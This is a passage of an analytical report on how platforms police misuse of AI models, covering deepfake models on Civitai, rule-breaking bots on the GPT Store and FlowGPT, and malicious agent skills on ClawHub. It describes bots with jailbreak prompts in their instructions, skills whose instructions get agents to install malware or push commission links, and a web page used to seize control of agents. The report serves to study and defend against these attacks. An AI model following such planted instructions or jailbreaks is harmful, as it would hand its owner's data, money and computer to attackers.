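These models received about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500, or one cent for every hundred downloads, so most uploaders must have had other reasons, such as attention. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier study of 87,000 Civitai models by Wei and colleagues, which found that creators of abusive content often became more prominent on the site. Civitai probably gained more from the visitors these models attracted, and from the Buzz those visitors bought to generate images, than from tips.

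Civitai's rules also made enforcement easy to avoid. The site prohibited sexual or suggestive depictions of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues found that the policy covered what the site displayed, not what a model could produce. An uploader could therefore advertise a model with ordinary portraits and hint at its purpose in the tags, and nearly 5,000 of the models were tagged "sexy".

The researchers also examined popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a large general-purpose site for sharing AI models. They used names and descriptions to class 1,884 of 10,191 models on Civitai as deepfake models, compared with 197 of 5,158 on Hugging Face. Part of the gap comes from the method, because on Civitai they looked only at LoRAs, which made up most of the celebrity models there. But Hugging Face's rules also prohibited depicting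 people without their explicit consent, although the site seemed to act mainly after complaints.

Civitai did enforce one rule well, its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make such images, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for child sexual abuse material. This fits the incentive model, since this material carries far greater legal risk, though the company may also have cared more about preventing it.

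### What payment companies demanded in 2025

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also stopped users from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, but didn't yet remove it.

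This wasn't enough for Civitai to keep its card processor. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the company told users they would soon be unable to use cards to buy Buzz or to start or renew memberships. It later added that the processor had left a day early, "without warning". Civitai offered annual memberships before the deadline and promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.

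Civitai then announced the removal of all models and images depicting real people, including innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had to finish that week. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. This is Civitai's account of what the payment companies wanted, and it had a reason to blame someone else for unpopular rules. Still, the timing strongly suggests that payments were the main pressure. Civitai had left thousands of these models up for more than two years and removed them only once it was losing its card payments.

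By October 2025 Civitai accepted card payments again, but on a separate site, Civitai Green, which carries only safe-for-work content. Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green would have its own currency and that the main site would continue to allow adult material. The payment companies' demands thus changed how users paid for adult content but did not end it.

Tensor.Art, a competitor of Civitai, announced "temporary" restrictions on pornography and celebrity models under the same pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. If several sites have to change their rules together, each risks losing fewer users to the others. 404 Media reported that users had meanwhile moved more than 5,000 of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face.

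### Payment companies as regulators

Payment companies quickly achieved what Civitai's own rules had not, because they can threaten a platform's whole income and don't need to prove that any particular image broke the law. Those are also the main reasons to object to their acting as regulators.

A regulator normally has to publish its rules and give reasons for a penalty, and a court can review its decision. Civitai's payment processor left early even after the company had banned whole categories of content. No independent body was available to hear the company's case, or that of a user whose work disappeared. People depicted without their consent had no formal role either, and the processor could have ignored their complaints without explaining why.

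The rules also covered lawful material. A ban on every image of a real person removes satire and ordinary portraits along with pornography, and fiction about hypnosis is generally legal. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure on Itch.io, a site for independent games, and contrasts it with Civitai, where people had used the models to cause real harm. Payment companies have also long refused to serve legal sex work. Yet 404 Media reported in an earlier article, *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, that Stripe turned away adult performers while handling payments for sites that produced nonconsensual AI pornography.

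The incentive model explains why processors overreach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a processor earns $30,000 a year in fees from a site and sees a 1% chance that a scandal there will cost it $5 million. The expected cost is $50,000, so it drops the site even if nearly everything on it is legal. Reviewing each image would cost more than the account is worth, so banning entire categories is cheaper.

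Payment processors' power over jailbreak prompts is more doubtful. The demands Civitai described concerned sexual content, violence and real people's likenesses, not text that helps someone write malware or a fraudulent email. PromptBase also cites payment processors only for its ban on explicit material. And processors have no payment to block when someone shares a prompt for free on Discord.

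## How well chatbot stores police the bots they run

A chatbot store has more direct control over misuse than a payment company because it runs the bots and can read their instructions, check their answers and switch them off. Yet researchers found thousands of bots on OpenAI's GPT Store and on FlowGPT that appeared to break the rules or produce harmful material, and many openly advertised this. When one team sent OpenAI a list of such bots, most of them disappeared within two weeks. This suggests that OpenAI could easily remove these bots but either hadn't found them or hadn't looked for them.

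### From publication to removal

Publishing a bot on the GPT Store required no programming. The builder wrote a system prompt and could upload up to 20 reference files, switch on tools such as web browsing, or connect the bot to an outside service. Visitors saw a name, a short description and a few "conversation starters" (sample questions to click on).

OpenAI policed these bots with automated checks, human reviewers and user reports, according to *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Automated checks can be crude. Character.AI checks what a builder types against a list of banned words, such as slurs, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the site. The researchers still found a bot described as a "pedophile", which they reported. Some builders also try to get past safeguards, and Graphika's *Character Flaws* describes communities that formed around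 doing so. Its examples of harmful bots include sexualised minors and characters that encourage eating disorders.

Human reviewers can judge context better than a word list can, but they can't read everything on a site with hundreds of thousands of bots. User reports help only if somebody objects to what a bot does.

A builder may want to appeal a removal by arguing that the store misread a harmless bot. The large studies of these stores counted bad bots that stayed up, so they don't measure how often a store removes a harmless one by mistake.

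### What outsiders can't see

The GPT Store showed a bot's system prompt only to its builder. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, obtained the system prompts of 22,961 of the 663,119 GPT Store bots they collected, or 3.5%, and had to reverse-engineer them. On FlowGPT, where builders could choose to publish their instructions, the researchers could read the prompts of 73% of bots, compared with 37% on Poe.

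Without the system prompt, an auditor has to rely on the public description, which may leave out a lot. Hou and colleagues used a language model to compare descriptions with instructions for 42,892 bots, and 35% scored below 0.6 out of 1 for consistency. Often the description just omitted details, but one FlowGPT bot described as "the most secure AI source" had complete malware code in its instructions.

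An auditor can also question the bots, but OpenAI limited each paying account to 40 prompts every three hours. Shen and colleagues estimated that sending one prompt to every bot they had found would take four to six years, which is about right for one account. Using all four of their accounts would still have taken more than a year and a half, and one prompt rarely reveals much.

The store itself doesn't have these problems, because it holds the system prompt and the reference files and processes every conversation. It can therefore catch a bot that gives harmful answers despite a harmless description, although checking conversations reduces privacy.

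A site that only lists bots has much less power to police them than a store that runs them. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that in March 2024, independent catalogues such as GPTs App and GPTs Hunter advertised about 798,000 and 507,000 of OpenAI's bots, respectively. These sites mostly copied the public listings and linked back to ChatGPT, so if they deleted a listing, the bot would still work.

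### GPTracker's search of the GPT Store

A team under Xinyue Shen, who also led the 2023 study of jailbreak prompts on forums, built a program called GPTracker to collect bots from the GPT Store. The store's homepage showed only about 200 bots, so every two weeks the program searched for each of the 10,000 most common English words. It collected 755,297 bots over eight months in 2024.

The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score how likely each bot was to fall into any of 11 forbidden categories, such as fraud or malware, based on its name, description and conversation starters. They chose a language model partly because simpler methods are poor at distinguishing meaning. For example, a bot that detects fake news and a bot that writes it can have very similar descriptions.

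The researchers labelled 459 bots by hand to decide which scores should count as suspicious. A cutoff of 0.70 worked best. It caught 83% of the bad bots in the sample, and 74% of the bots it flagged were bad. At a cutoff of 0.90, 81% of the flagged bots were bad, but the method caught only 21% of the bad bots. A store that relied on this method alone would therefore have to delete many harmless bots or miss most of the harmful ones.

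The researchers avoided this by having two of them review all 3,166 flagged bots and keep only the 2,051 that both considered misused. Those bots came from 1,634 builders. The bot count is probably too low. The test sample contained no bots that scored below 0.5, so the real sensitivity may be lower than 83%. The method also can't catch a builder who writes an innocent description.

The 2,051 bots varied widely in how much harm they could do. Of these, 710 were categorised as illegal activity, 544 as fraud and 338 as economic harm, which included gambling. Many of the "fraud" bots rewrote AI-generated text so that detection software wouldn't recognise it, which is more useful to students than to criminals. One builder made 97 of these bots in four hours. The most popular misused bot also rewrote text to avoid detection, and had about 300,000 conversations. It ranked 18th in the store's writing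 category, so OpenAI was promoting a bot that broke its rules.

Shen and colleagues also tried the conversation starters of 1,314 misused bots. In conversations that used no extra tools, the bots answered 84% of the malware questions, 77% of those about illegal activity and 59% of those about fraud. The researchers report ordinary ChatGPT's response in only one case, so we can't easily tell how much the bots added. In that case, a question about crossing borders illegally, ChatGPT refused but the bot answered. The bot's system prompt contained a jailbreak prompt of a type familiar from the forums of 2023.

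Bots connected to outside services answered every question about illegal activity, but only 49 conversations across all categories involved such bots, too few to show that the connection was the reason.

Some builders used bots to lure users to suspected malicious websites. The researchers checked the web addresses attached to all the bots and found 50 that at least four security companies considered malicious. These addresses appeared on 446 bots, most of which looked legitimate. One builder made 21 bots about subjects such as cryptocurrency and quantum computing, all sending users to a site that redirected them to a suspected phishing page.

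Web addresses are a poor guide to whether their owners' bots are harmful, though. Hou and colleagues used a looser standard and found 677 suspicious addresses, whose owners had published 4,264 bots. Only 106 of those bots had harmful instructions.

### What the fast removals show about detection

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 bots to OpenAI on September 11, 2024. By September 25, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, and more disappeared in the following weeks. This was the largest wave of removals of misused bots in their data.

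Many of these bots had been on the site for months. The researchers found them without special access, using one of OpenAI's own smaller models and text that any visitor could read. At a minute per bot, each reviewer could read all 3,166 listings in about 53 hours. OpenAI could have run the same search and also had access to the bots' system prompts, so it most likely had not made this kind of search a priority.

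Other explanations are possible. OpenAI may have set a high threshold for removal in its automated checks to avoid deleting harmless bots. It may also have removed the reported bots without close review, in which case the 73% doesn't confirm the researchers' judgement. OpenAI may have considered the bots that stayed up longer acceptable, or it may not have got to them yet.

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the sensitivity of its review from the removals, either, because they don't know how many bots it had already blocked. Suppose 2,000 bad bots got through. The review's sensitivity would be 90% if OpenAI had blocked another 18,000 and 20% if it had blocked another 500, but the GPT Store would look the same to a visitor in both cases.

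Five builders made a new version of a bot after the original was removed. One of them lost a bot with "jailbroken" in its title around the end of July 2024 and published a replacement without that word on August 3. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could match only bots from the same account and would have missed anyone who came back under another name. On November 12, the researchers sent OpenAI a second list, with 247 more bots.

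### Six stores in 2024

Hou and colleagues looked at more stores in the same period. Over five months they collected 786,036 bots from the GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe, Character.AI, Coze and Cici. They saw 5,462 disappear, but attributed only 132 of these removals to probable policy violations. OpenAI removed about ten times as many as those 132 in the two weeks after it received GPTracker's list.

Researchers classed 15,996 bots as malicious, out of 57,317 whose instructions they had. They describe the malicious bots as having generated harmful content, but they identified them from their instructions, not their answers. Llama 3, a model from Meta, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 1 in 14 categories, including sex, violence, profanity and gambling. A separate program searched the instructions for words from a list of 31,783 "toxic" terms in eight languages. A bot counted as malicious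 if its scores added up to at least 0.6 and its instructions contained two or more of the listed terms.

Both conditions are easy to meet. A bot that scored 0.1 in six categories would pass the first test, and the most common words on the list included "love", "fight" and "power", so an adventure story could meet both. The word list could also match an instruction not to be "offensive" or "explicit", although the model should have recognised some of these cases.

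The researchers used a more demanding test for cybercrime and disinformation. They searched for relevant bots and asked them, in plain language without jailbreaks, to do things like write a phishing email. They found that 616 bots, fewer than one in a thousand of all those collected, could carry out at least one such task. Of these, 198 could write malware.

The researchers also tested the stores' review process by publishing a harmless-looking bot on both the GPT Store and FlowGPT, one for managing tasks and one for taking notes. Each bot's reference files included a list of phishing addresses. Both stores accepted the bots, and anyone who opened them could retrieve the addresses. The researchers then deleted the bots. Two bots are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that neither store reliably checked uploaded files before publication.

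### Why the two counts differ

Dividing each study's count by the number of bots it collected gives 2.0% for Hou and colleagues and 0.27% for GPTracker. But Hou and colleagues could read the instructions of only 7% of their bots, so the 2.0% is correct only if all the others were harmless. Among the bots they could read, the share was 27.9%.

| Study and store | How the researchers identified bad bots | Bots examined | Bad bots | Share |
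|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, GPT Store | Public listing, confirmed by two people | 755,297 | 2,051 | 0.27% |
| Hou and colleagues, all six stores | Instructions, flagged by a model and a word list | 57,317 | 15,996 | 27.9% |
| Hou and colleagues, GPT Store | Same | 22,961 | About 730 | 3.2% |
| Hou and colleagues, FlowGPT | Same | 24,983 | 13,562 | 54.3% |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of stores. FlowGPT accounted for 85% of the bots that Hou and colleagues classed as malicious, and GPTracker didn't cover it. FlowGPT hosted a lot of role-play, which often includes sex and violence, so the 54% of its bots classed as malicious would not all help with a crime. Character.AI's share was 26%, but the researchers had found its bots by searching for toxic terms.

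On the GPT Store alone, the two figures still differ, at 3.2% and 0.27%. Reading a bot's instructions can reveal things its listing hides, which would make the higher figure more accurate. But a low bar for "malicious" inflates that figure, and nobody manually checked all the flagged bots behind it, as GPTracker's team did for theirs.

A smaller study found a rate between the two. According to Shen and colleagues, Su's team reviewed 1,000 bots by hand and found eight that were misused, or 0.8%. If those 1,000 were a random sample, the true rate was probably between about 0.35% and 1.6%. This would mean that GPTracker missed some bad bots, but that the large majority of bots on the GPT Store were acceptable.

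### Sexual and violent bots on FlowGPT

Li and colleagues (2026) studied what FlowGPT's bots wrote. They collected 376 "NSFW" bots in May 2024, before the site's owner turned to Emochi. Users had posted 307 conversations on the public pages of 160 of these bots, and the researchers analysed them all.

They had ChatGPT and Google's moderation tool check each conversation. ChatGPT found sexual content in the bot's side of 64% of them, and Google's tool found it in 44%. Sexual content is unsurprising from bots with this tag, but it is more troubling that in 23% of conversations by ChatGPT's count, or 17% by Google's, the bot produced it although the user had written nothing sexual. The tag gives visitors some warning, but a person who opens a role-play character to chat hasn't necessarily asked for sexual content.

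The figures for violence are much less certain. ChatGPT flagged it in 19% of the bots' replies and Google's tool in 5%, and ChatGPT agreed poorly with the human reviewers on this question. Users chose which conversations to share, so the sample may favour the most explicit ones or leave out those that people found embarrassing.

A few conversations went beyond adult fiction. Two were about making bombs, though one bot's advice was of little practical use because it began with obtaining highly enriched uranium. In another, a bot wrote a sexual story about a young boy. That conversation was on a public page, so FlowGPT could have found it without searching private messages.

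Google's image tool rated the profile pictures of 75 of the 376 bots as likely or very likely to be pornographic, and a similar Microsoft tool gave 52 a high score for sexual content. FlowGPT could have run the same commercial tools on every picture before displaying it.

### Medical bots on the GPT Store

From January 20 to 22, 2026, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood searched the GPT Store for 171 medical terms and found 6,233 bots after removing irrelevant results (*Do No Harm?*, 2026). They tested 1,500 of them: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of that ranking and 250 from the bottom.

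Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the risk that each bot broke OpenAI's rules on health advice, scams, privacy or illegal activity, based on the bot's name, description and conversation starters. A statistical method that sorts scores into two groups set the cutoff at 0.45, and 49.8% of the bots scored above it. The share was 54% among the most popular bots and 34% among the least popular. Popular bots made up two-thirds of the sample but only a sixth of all the medical bots, so the share among all of them was probably lower, somewhere between 37% and 49%.

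Even so, it is more than a hundred times GPTracker's 0.27%, for the same store and with a similar method. The main reason is probably how each study defined a violation. OpenAI's rules restricted medical advice but, as Ogundoyin and colleagues acknowledge, didn't make clear how much difference a disclaimer or a narrow purpose made, and they turned the rules into specific criteria themselves. Shen and colleagues had left out health advice because OpenAI's guidance was so vague that they expected to flag acceptable bots. When the researchers checked a fifth of the results by hand, they agreed with Gemini about 90% of the time, but this shows only that they and the model applied the same criteria consistently, and OpenAI might have applied different criteria.

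The accuracy results don't depend on how anyone interprets the rules. The researchers asked each bot a diagnostic question from a medical exam five times, and Gemini graded the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92, but a quarter of the bots scored 0.8 or lower. The researchers didn't give ordinary ChatGPT the same test, so the errors may not come from the bots' instructions.

A bot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its popularity or reviews, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.05. Patients often can't tell when a confident medical answer is wrong, and 91% of the 6,233 bots had no ratings. A store that relies on user complaints will therefore miss most bad medical advice.

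Of the 6,233 bots, 170 could send information to outside services. Such bots are supposed to link to a privacy policy, but the researchers could open a policy for only 73 of the 170. Thirteen of the others had broken links, which a simple program could have found.

### From the GPT Store to plugins

OpenAI is now closing this system down by retiring user-made GPTs on all ChatGPT plans, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. It encourages builders to move their GPTs to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. People with personal accounts can still use existing GPTs but can no longer create or publish them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. For the business customers affected, OpenAI ended GPT creation on October 26, 2026 and scheduled retirement for December 11, with an extension to February 11, 2027 for some.

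As a more ambitious replacement, OpenAI set out in September 2026 to make ChatGPT an app store for AI, where companies such as Adobe can offer their software inside the chat (CNA, *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI*, 2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and will suggest apps during conversations when one seems useful, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (Сизов, 2026). A bad app that gets through review could then reach people who never searched for it.

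Company administrators can decide which plugins staff may install, according to OpenAI (2026). People with personal accounts have no administrator, so they depend more on OpenAI's own review.

The move lets OpenAI recheck old bots before they become plugins. That review will need to cover more than GPTracker's did, because a plugin connected to someone's files or email may be able to act on them as well as give bad advice.

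## Agent skills: when the listed prompt can act on a computer

An agent that loads a malicious skill can run commands on its owner's computer, steal passwords or destroy data, whereas a bot in a chatbot store mostly answers questions. In early 2026, criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw. ClawHub has since added several automated checks, but they miss some harmful skills and flag thousands that are probably harmless.

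### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and dozens of other agent products have adopted it (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts and reference files. For example, a skill for handling PDFs might include a script that extracts text and a paragraph on when to run it.

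The agent loads a skill in three steps. When it starts up, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When its owner makes a request, the model uses the descriptions to choose a relevant skill and reads that skill's full instructions. It then opens other files or runs scripts as the instructions require. The agent receives a script's output but not its code, so it can't determine what else the script did.

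Nothing in the format checks that the description matches the instructions. Authors can list the tools a skill needs, but the software that runs it doesn't have to enforce the list. Anthropic's Claude Code applies the list, but the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. A user typically approves a skill once, when installing it, and that approval covers everything the skill does later, even if its author changes the instructions.

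The damage a bad skill can do depends on where it runs. Through Anthropic's API, it runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the user's files. In Claude Code, the same skill has all the user's privileges unless the user turns on isolation.

### How instructions do damage with little code

A malicious skill may contain almost nothing that antivirus software would recognise. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, gives an example in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). None of the programs flagged a skill called "Yahoo Finance". According to the skill's instructions, however, users first had to download and run another program, which was the malware.

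This trick works on people because real AI tools often need extra software. The agent can also carry out the harmful step itself. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a skill that made GIF images while its script downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files, with only the normal result visible to the agent.

Some skills do harm without malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one on ClawHub that posed as a financial adviser. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of products from the publisher's website and recommend them using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without editing the skill. Another skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that the skill's operator could buy a new token cheaply before everyone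 else.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw under another name in November 2025 as a weekend project. It runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp. After its final change of name in late January 2026, it gained 60,000 GitHub stars (similar to likes) in four days, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). ClawHub grew with it but didn't review submissions. As explained in *ClawHavoc*, by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

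Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to January 27. On January 31, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.

The security company Koi found the campaign and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how Oren Yomtov, with help from his OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, or 12%, and attributed 335 of them to the campaign. Most of these used the same fake requirement to install another program. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others as YouTube utilities or software updaters. Another 29 had names like "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's tool.

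On Macs, the extra program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, private files and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The attackers didn't have to write the malware. They only needed a way to get people to run it, which ClawHub provided for free.

A few skills worked differently. One did provide weather reports, but it also sent its publisher the file where OpenClaw keeps the owner's keys for paid AI services.

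Attackers also inflated download counts and ratings. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a report by the security company AuthMind that one malicious skill reached the top of its category this way. Users had few other signs of quality, so faking popularity was an effective way to gain their trust.

It also makes the number of victims hard to estimate. Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious skills from one account were still available on February 5 and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. Some of those downloads may have been fake, and some real users may have ignored the instruction to install the extra program.

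### Why the counts differ

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About February 1 | Skills on ClawHub during its audit | 341, including 335 from one campaign |
| VirusTotal | February 2 | Skills it had analysed so far from hightower6eu | 314 |
| Antiy CERT | February 5 | Packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub | 1,184, including 677 from hightower6eu |
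| Koi, updated | February 16 | Skills it had found as ClawHub grew past 10,700 | 824 |

Antiy CERT's 677 is the best available count of hightower6eu's skills. It covers a few more days than VirusTotal's 314 and includes skills that ClawHub had already deleted. VirusTotal noted that its own count was unfinished and still rising. Koi's 335 is the size of a campaign that may have involved several accounts.

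Antiy CERT attributes 354 skills to that account on January 31 alone, more than Koi found in the whole campaign a day or so later. ClawHub may have removed some before Koi looked, or Antiy CERT may have counted repeated uploads that Koi didn't.

The inclusion of deleted packages probably also explains why Antiy CERT's total is higher than Koi's later one. Neither total counts distinct attacks. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's public archive, but only 100 remained after they removed exact copies. Uploading the same skill many times still helps an attacker, because each listing is another chance for it to be found.

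### A registry that few people review

ClawHub kept growing after the campaign. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that its listings rose from 33,399 on March 20 to 65,175 on June 22, an increase of 95%. New listings peaked in March and had dropped sharply by May.

User feedback provides little help in spotting harmful skills. In June, 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that the researchers could read, 85% contained text suggesting that they used sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or connecting to the internet. Most useful skills need to do something on a computer, so these capabilities alone don't make a skill dangerous. But so many skills appear to have them that a registry can't limit its review to a small group that could do harm.

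### How much the scanners catch

ClawHub showed results from three scanners: a program that searches for risky patterns in code and text, a language model that reads the skill, and VirusTotal. Of the 61,990 skills with a verdict from all three, 23,702 (38%) received conflicting verdicts. All three scanners flagged only 446 skills as suspicious or malicious.

To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March, and Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent that pool. The language model caught 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, compared with 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for the pattern search. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

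These figures don't measure how well the scanners detect malware, because the reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person should look at, including privacy problems. A skill from an honest but careless author could therefore be flagged. The pool was also less than half a percent of the registry and contained only skills that hadn't changed since March.

Some scanners do much better on known attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their own program, MalSkills, on the 100 distinct malicious skills from ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones. A scanner from Cisco caught 96 but wrongly flagged 23. The weakest of the five rival tools caught only four. The malicious skills came from published reports, so a new kind of attack would probably be harder to detect.

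The researchers then ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious, or 0.27% of the total. Of the 37,858 skills collected from ClawHub, 230 were confirmed malicious, or about 0.6%. Both rates are minimums, because nobody reviewed the skills that MalSkills didn't flag.

### Why most alarms can be false

When malicious skills are this rare, even a fairly accurate scanner can produce far more false alarms than real finds. Let b be the share of skills that are malicious, s the scanner's sensitivity, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless skills it flags. The share of its flags that are correct is

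s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

If 0.27% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings are malicious, that is 176 skills. A scanner with 61% sensitivity would catch about 107 of them and miss 69. If it also flagged 5% of the 64,999 harmless skills, it would raise about 3,250 false alarms, and only about one flag in 31 would be correct.

Of these inputs, only the number of listings is a direct measurement of what the example needs. The 0.27% comes from seven registries combined, and the 61% comes from the small pool, which used a broader definition of a bad skill. The 5% is an assumption, although it matches MalSkills' result on the 200 test skills. The table holds the 61% fixed and varies the other two rates.

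| Share malicious | False-alarm rate | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 5% | 107 | 3,250 | 3% |
| 0.61%, the rate for ClawHub alone | 5% | About 240 | About 3,240 | 7% |
| 0.27% | 19%, from Xiong and Zhang's test of the language model | 107 | About 12,200 | 1% |
| 0.27% | 0.15%, from MalSkills' search of seven registries | 107 | About 100 | 52% |

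The false-alarm rate matters most, and it varies widely between studies. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its test but only 220 of about 150,000 (about 0.15%) in the registries. The popular skills in the test may have been more complex, with more of the installation steps that trigger false alarms. MalSkills may also have missed more malicious skills in the registries, since its sensitivity there is unknown.

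Given odds like those in the first three rows, a registry shouldn't delete skills just because a scanner flags them, but it could have people review the flags. At ten minutes each, the roughly 3,360 flags in the first row would take 560 hours. New listings are more manageable. ClawHub gained about 350 a day between March and June, which would mean around 18 flags and three hours of work a day. Updates to existing skills would add to this, and March was much busier, but the cost of review seems modest compared with what one stolen cryptocurrency wallet can be worth.

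### What ClawHub and other registries have changed

ClawHub's maintainers removed many of the malicious skills by hand in early February. They also let users report skills, and the site automatically hides any skill that three people report. This is fast, but three colluding accounts could presumably also hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. Skills classed as malicious can't be downloaded, and suspicious ones carry a warning, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. The project also brought in security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*.

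Between February and May, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two used the same kind of fake requirement as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them. Another came with a file so large that some scanners would skip it. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Two of the five repeated a trick already used in more than 300 skills, which suggests that the checks were missing fairly obvious cases, though five is not an estimate of how many harmful skills were there.

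On June 1 ClawHub announced that it would also use SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting process. Another language model uses the results of all the scanners and information about the skill's origin to class the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub also produces a "skill card" documenting the skill. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they know the system well but aren't independent of it.

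In a snapshot from May 31, this process classed 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 and SkillSpector had flagged 14, while no scanner had flagged 50 of them. This supports using several kinds of evidence, although the verdicts came from a model and nobody has published a human check of them. The 0.3% is close to MalSkills' 0.27%, but that may be a coincidence. ClawHub's "malicious" category includes tools for getting past websites' defences against bots, which may do what the person installing them wants.

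Another 25,504 skills, or 38%, were labelled "suspicious". These include skills with vague descriptions or broad access to the user's accounts, and even one by an OpenClaw maintainer for controlling a Roku TV device. A warning on more than a third of the catalogue does little to help users choose, and many will probably learn to ignore it.

ClawHub has also closed off some public information. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that ClawHub's GitHub archive kept distributing malicious skills after the first clean-up, despite several complaints. PolySwarm, a security company, reported that attackers had moved their fake instructions into the comments under skills. By late June, Xiong and Zhang could no longer access the archive or the text of the comments. Removing them may have protected users, but it makes it harder for outsiders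 to check how well ClawHub is doing.

Other registries have added checks too. Skills.sh uses scanners from three security companies, and Skills Directory advertises its own. MalSkills still found seven malicious skills on skills.sh and 25 on Skills Directory. In July 2026 a malicious skill on skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations, according to research by Zenity Labs that Li, Wu and colleagues cite. It collected passwords and access keys from software developers' computers. The platforms hosting it took it down within twelve hours of being notified. Copies remained on other sites and on the computers of people who had installed it, and the skill format has no way to recall them.

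### Who is behind an account

Almost every listing on ClawHub names an owner, but only by account name. Li, Wu and colleagues report that no skill marketplace requires publishers to verify their identity. The twelve accounts that Antiy CERT linked to malicious skills therefore looked much like any other new accounts.

Identity checks like those app stores run on developers would make it harder for a banned publisher to return. They wouldn't stop someone from taking over an honest publisher's account, which PolySwarm thinks may have happened with some of the twelve. They would also discourage hobbyists who want to share a skill anonymously.

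A limit on uploads could have greatly reduced the number of malicious packages without requiring publishers to give their names. Three of the twelve accounts published 1,127 of the 1,184 malicious packages. If ClawHub had limited new publishers to five skills a day, hightower6eu could have uploaded only five on January 31 instead of 354. The attackers could have used more accounts, but they would have needed about 70, each at least a week old, to match that day's uploads.

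Koc and colleagues describe digital signatures as a proposed next step for ClawHub. A signature can show which account published a skill and whether anyone has changed its files since, but not whether the instructions are safe. It also doesn't cover web pages that the skill tells the agent to read. In June 2026 researchers at Air Security used such a page to gain control of more than 26,000 agents, according to Li, Wu and colleagues. The skill's files were harmless and passed every scanner. The researchers added the harmful instructions to the page afterwards, so a signature on the files would have stayed valid.

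## Selling jailbroken access, and how model providers respond

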